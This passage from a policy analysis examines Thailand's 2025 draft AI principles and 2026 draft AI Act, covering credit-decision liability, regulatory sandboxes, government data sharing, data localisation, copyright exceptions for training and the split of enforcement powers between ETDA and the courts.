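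Under the 2026 draft, the ban on broad-scale discrimination would not cover a single mistaken identity, though it might cover software that rejected everyone from her province. The high-risk duties would not apply either, unless a decree could somehow connect lending with one of the listed fields. Without those duties, the bank probably would not have violated the act, so she would have no claim under section 62. If she had applied through a chatbot, the bank might have to tell her that she was talking to a machine, but not why the machine turned her down. If the act counts a state-owned bank as a government agency, such a bank might have to assess the software and enter it in the public register.

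If a decree covered lending, and the bank had appointed nobody to oversee the software, she could claim from the bank or its supplier without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the violation caused her a loss, and the bank could delete the logs after six months. BSA proposes naming credit decisions as high-risk, which would extend those duties to her case, but it also proposes deleting the section that lets her claim without proving fault.

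## Sandboxes, data and the oversight body

The third approach is meant to promote AI as well as restrict its dangerous uses. Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat discuss regulatory sandboxes more than any other means of promotion, and they think sandboxes could keep overly strict rules from stifling innovation. But they don't explain who would run a sandbox, which rules it would relax or what would happen if a test hurt someone. ETDA addressed all three points in its 2025 draft principles.

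### How a company would test its product

Take a company whose software looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Under the 2025 principles, as Tilleke & Gibbins summarises them, a test would have gone roughly like this:

1. The company signs an agreement with the government agency that oversees the sandbox.
2. It tests the software in real conditions but in a controlled setting, perhaps two hospitals where a doctor checks every result.
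3. It may develop the software with personal data that someone collected for another purpose, provided this serves the public interest. The hospitals' old X-rays could therefore become training data.
4. If the software causes harm and the company acted in good faith, the authorities do not penalise it. An injured patient can still sue for damages.

The third step relaxes the most important rule, which requires consent for using health records. These records are sensitive data under the Personal Data Protection Act, and UNESCO explains that using them requires the patient's explicit consent unless another legal basis applies. Firms in the sandboxes that the two TDRI researchers describe would still follow data privacy law. ETDA was therefore offering companies more leeway than the researchers had suggested, and patients would have had less control over their records.

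The data protection regulator would be a better judge of what serves the public interest than an agency that runs a sandbox, because the agency wants its trials to succeed. The regulator already sees AI as part of its job. Galvez (2026), in *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*, reports the regulator's view that the existing act is an enforceable framework for any AI that processes personal data.

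The protection in the fourth step is modest, because a start-up may fear a damages claim more than a fine. But if ETDA had also waived civil liability, patients harmed by the company's experiment would have had to bear their own losses.

The 2026 draft Act also provides for sandboxes, which Tilleke & Gibbins describes as a framework for testing AI in regulated sectors. The X-ray company would qualify, but a company in a field with no regulator might have nowhere to apply. The plan still includes the reuse of data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). Neither the law firm nor BSA mentions a good-faith protection like the one in the 2025 principles. If the draft has no such protection, its strict liability could leave a participant worse off than under the earlier text. The draft exempts research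 before a product's release, but a trial on real patients may not count as research.

The sandbox provisions would probably take effect as soon as the act is published, 180 days before the chapters on risk control and supervision. At first, the act itself would impose few duties that a sandbox could relax, so early participants would mainly need relief from older rules, such as those on medical devices or road vehicles. They would have to get that relief from the agencies that enforce those rules.

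### What the readiness report wants from sandboxes

The two TDRI researchers want sandboxes mainly to give firms room to innovate, whereas Recommendation 6.3 of the UNESCO readiness report proposes them mainly so that regulators can learn before they write permanent rules. In the report's example, developers of self-driving cars would run limited trials in a fenced-off zone or on designated public routes. Officials would watch how the cars behaved and consult insurers, city authorities and pedestrians before settling the rules on liability, data and road safety.

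This is a good use of a sandbox, because nobody can predict how a car will cope with Bangkok traffic without testing it there. But UNESCO goes too far in saying that sandboxes will ensure there are no adverse effects, since a trial with a few hundred people can easily miss an error that affects one person in ten thousand. The report would also extend sandboxes to health diagnostics, credit scoring and predictive policing. Unlike patients, people whom the police stop because of experimental software cannot decline to take part in the trial, and the report's recommendation includes no rules on consent or compensation for them. The recommendation has medium priority and runs to 2028, two years beyond the deadline for the national risk framework.

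The government's first sandbox may be for its own use of AI. In August 2026 the national digital economy commission discussed a sandbox in which the digital ministry and its agencies would test guidelines for using AI in government, according to MLex's *Thailand digital agency weighs AI governance sandbox, 5G-Advanced upgrade* (2026). This sandbox would not need an AI act. ETDA said in 2025 that most of its measures to support innovation could go ahead without new legislation.

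### Sandboxes without shared data

At the March 2026 roundtable with TDRI's Saliltorn, participants considered sandboxes valuable but limited by problems with government data. Many agencies hold separate datasets in incompatible systems. The Tech for Good Institute cites self-driving vehicles, drones and AI agents as technologies that involve several ministries. A trial of delivery drones, for instance, might need flight data from the aviation authority, maps from the city and accident records from the police. If the agencies cannot share these, the regulator learns little from the trial. The participants called for secure data-sharing standards across government, stronger coordination between agencies and closer cooperation with companies.

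The objection is strong for drones but much weaker for the X-ray software, since two hospitals could test it with their own images. But the problem appears in health too as soon as a trial grows, because Health Link, the state system hospitals use to exchange patient records, does not work fully with other health platforms.

A preliminary TDRI study cited by UNESCO supports the participants' diagnosis. It found poor data quality, inefficient collection, a lack of common standards and too few officials with the skills to manage data. It also found that the state had no systematic way to identify its most valuable datasets. Agencies do share some data through the Government Data Exchange, which handled over 44 million transactions in 2023, but that figure does not show whether researchers or start-ups can get what they need from the system.

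Trisadikoon and Amponkitviwat, the two researchers behind the third approach (one surname is spelled differently there), describe the same problem in small-business lending. In *Beyond Credit Access*, they find that the central bank's plan for data-based lending lacks both a legal framework for sharing data across sectors and systems that connect public and private bodies. Both also took part in another roundtable, and Tech for Good Institute's summary of it, *Responsive Data Governance for Thailand’s Digital Economy*, describes data sharing between government agencies as a crucial foundation. People at TDRI have therefore been most consistent on data sharing.

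### A separate law on data sharing

The readiness report recommends a national legal framework for sharing and pooling data (recommendation 1.1), with high priority and a 2026 deadline. Agencies would publish good data in standard, machine-readable formats, starting with the datasets users most want. The framework would favour anonymised and non-personal data, and companies would get incentives to contribute their own data. Recommendation 5.3 would reward private contributors with exclusive rights to the pooled data. This might persuade companies to join, but it could also shut out the small developers who most need the data.

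The 2026 draft Act would set up data sharing through the Big Data Institute, a public organisation. The institute has also proposed a separate law that goes into far more detail. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Launches Public Consultation on Draft Data-Sharing Law* (2026) describes its main rules:

- Agencies would have to connect to a central platform run by the institute.
- An agency that receives a request from another agency would have 90 days to respond.
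- Companies could request government data for research and development, once the institute had checked their security and privacy safeguards.
- A new committee under the digital economy minister would settle disputes.

This is a serious answer to the roundtable's complaint and carries out a good part of recommendation 1.1, but it has two weaknesses. Ninety days is a long wait in the middle of a trial. Also, the participants complained about agencies, but the proposed fines apply only to companies, for example when they refuse to hand over data in an emergency. An agency that delays would face only the dispute committee.

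Before sharing personal data, an agency would have to remove identifying details, obtain consent or confirm that the data protection act allows the disclosure. The last option may soon become easier because, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a bill to amend the act would expand its public-interest ground to cover disclosures that the law requires government agencies to make.

### Data that must stay in Thailand

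The draft Act could also restrict the movement of data. Under section 50, the national committee on AI could require state agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to use AI systems that process data within Thailand. The purpose is to protect "data of national importance", which the draft does not define.

The roundtable's participants took a different view of digital sovereignty, arguing that Thailand may not be able to build every layer of AI technology itself and should aim for the capacity to govern the systems it uses, whoever owns them. That would mean setting guardrails with suppliers and avoiding dependence on any one of them. BSA wants ETDA to drop section 50 because security software works by comparing threats across many countries. The technical argument is sound, though BSA's members sell such services from abroad. BSA's fallback proposal, a published list of government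 uses directly linked to national security, would protect the most sensitive records without requiring every hospital and bank to process data locally.

### Copyright and training data

Developers also need text and images from outside government. Text and data mining uses software to find patterns in large amounts of such material, and training an AI model usually involves copying the material first. Thai copyright law does not make clear whether its existing exceptions allow this.

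Recommendation 6.2 proposes studying an exception for non-commercial data mining, particularly for research, education and innovation in the public interest. Commercial developers would operate under a fair system that might include licences or payment. The recommendation also calls for clearer patent guidelines for AI inventions. It has medium priority and a 2028 deadline.

In the 2025 principles, ETDA proposed an exception similar to the EU's. It would have let commercial developers mine online material unless the rights holder had reserved it. This is more generous to developers than paid licensing, because a Thai start-up could use thousands of news articles without negotiating with each publisher. But a novelist who had never heard of the rule would lose control of her work because she hadn't reserved it. Licensing puts the burden on developers instead, which favours large AI companies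 that can afford to pay.

Neither BSA nor Tilleke & Gibbins mentions such an exception in its account of the 2026 draft. ETDA has probably moved the question to a separate forum, since BSA mentions contributing to the agency's AI and Copyright Working Group. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that Vietnam's 2025 intellectual property law already permits AI training on lawfully published material if this does not unreasonably harm the owners' interests.

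### Who checks the national plan

The readiness report makes two criticisms of how Thailand runs its national AI plan. Private companies are under-represented on the National AI Committee compared with their role in the field. The plan also needs a proper evaluation before each new phase, but nobody carries one out. The committee's annual report lists achievements in general terms and does not analyse what went wrong.

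Recommendation 2.1 addresses the second criticism with a system of performance indicators, data collection and regular reporting. UNESCO suggests the National AI Committee could be in charge of it. But the committee also leads the plan's implementation, so it would be evaluating its own work. An outside evaluator, such as the state audit office or a university, would be more credible. The governance recommendations don't resolve the first criticism, because none of them would change the committee's membership.

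Thailand has bodies that set standards, calibrate instruments and accredit laboratories, but they are not ready to judge whether an AI system is fair, robust or explainable. Recommendation 2.2 calls for them to develop that ability, and for dedicated test facilities and checks on products already on the market. Testing capacity also matters for sandboxes, because a regulator without a laboratory has to rely largely on the company's own measurements. Tun-atiruj reports that the 2026 draft includes standards and certification. In mid-2026, ETDA ran what Tanaset calls the country's first AI red-teaming exercise, in which testers attacked AI systems in the banking sector to find their weaknesses.

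Under recommendation 2.3, Thailand would explore creating a dedicated centre for AI governance and policy, built on ETDA's expertise. The centre could later serve Southeast Asia as a UNESCO Category 2 Centre, an institute associated with UNESCO but not part of it. This work is well under way. ETDA's AI Governance Center became the AI Governance Practice Centre in June 2026, and the agency hopes for UNESCO recognition in early 2028. The idea was not new, since Tech for Good Institute's *Rules in Action* records that Thailand announced the practice centre at a UNESCO forum in June 2025.

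### From advice to enforcement

In 2025 ETDA proposed that the AI Governance Center, rather than a new regulator, oversee the law. The center would have continued to do research, advise organisations and support pilot projects and sandboxes. Sectoral regulators would have shared the power to issue orders.

The 2026 draft is more ambitious. Tanaset describes a new National AI Committee with legal powers, while Digital Policy Alert says the act would designate an existing committee. Both accounts could be correct if the act gives a legal basis to the Prime Minister's present committee, which has so far given informal guidance. Besides its powers over prohibited uses and local processing, the committee could set terms in AI suppliers' contracts with government agencies or critical infrastructure, including terms on security, risk management and what happens when a contract ends.

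BSA objects that a contract would be treated as including the terms even if the parties did not know of them when they negotiated. The EU uses voluntary model clauses instead. Mandatory terms could help a provincial hospital that has little bargaining power against a large supplier, but they should apply only to contracts signed after the committee publishes them.

ETDA would enforce the act, but sources disagree about what it could do without a court. Tanaset writes that the agency could suspend a service or block a system. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, it could only ask a court to do so, and BSA also refers to suspension by court order. The latter two accounts are more detailed and agree with each other, so they are probably right.

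| Measure | 2025 draft principles | 2026 draft Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting faults | No separate power described | ETDA orders the provider or deployer to correct them |
| Stopping a service | Enforcement agency and sectoral regulators order it jointly | Court orders it, at ETDA's request and with the minister's approval |
| Removing a product | Officials seize products that contain prohibited AI | Court orders a recall, by the same route |
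| Blocking access | Authorities order platforms to block the service, or internet providers if that fails | Court orders internet providers to block it if the provider does not comply |

The court's role protects companies from a hasty or political decision, which matters when an order could end a business. It also slows the response to a dangerous system. For lesser violations, the draft sets fines of 1 million to 5 million baht (about US$30,000 to US$150,000), which would hurt a start-up but not a global technology company. For a large provider, the threat of a blocking order would be the main deterrent.

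ETDA would thus both help companies adopt AI and punish them for misusing it. Tanaset describes both roles without objecting to either. One advantage of combining them is that officials who run trials learn how the technology fails. But companies may hesitate to tell an adviser about a fault if the adviser's colleagues can fine them. A rule against sharing companies' sandbox disclosures with enforcement staff, except when people are in danger, would ease this problem.

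### Sectoral regulators or one authority

Rajah & Tann Asia finds that the 2026 draft does not clearly designate a single regulator and expects each sector's authority to write its own AI rules. In 2025, ETDA cited these authorities' knowledge of their own fields. They also have inspectors, licensing powers and working relationships with the companies in their sectors. A new central authority would need years to build the same knowledge of aircraft or medicines.

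The main argument for central control is consistency, which is why BSA wants a single list of high-risk uses, changed only after consultation with industry. The roundtable adds that some technologies span several ministries. A delivery drone operator, for example, might have to satisfy aviation, telecommunications and data protection authorities, each with its own forms and its own standard for acceptable risk.

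In their 2025 article, TDRI researchers Trisadikoon and Umponkitviwat mention sector-specific rules as part of a model that could encourage growth. A year earlier, in a Thai article on regulating the digital economy, they warned that Thailand divides the work among many agencies, which then have trouble cooperating. These positions are compatible if sectoral regulators apply the rules and a central body sets a common method for judging risk, assigns each cross-sector product a lead regulator and settles disputes. The 2025 principles came close to this by having a central agency coordinate the regulators. The 2026 draft still seems to lack a common method, and the national committee would be the natural body to set one.
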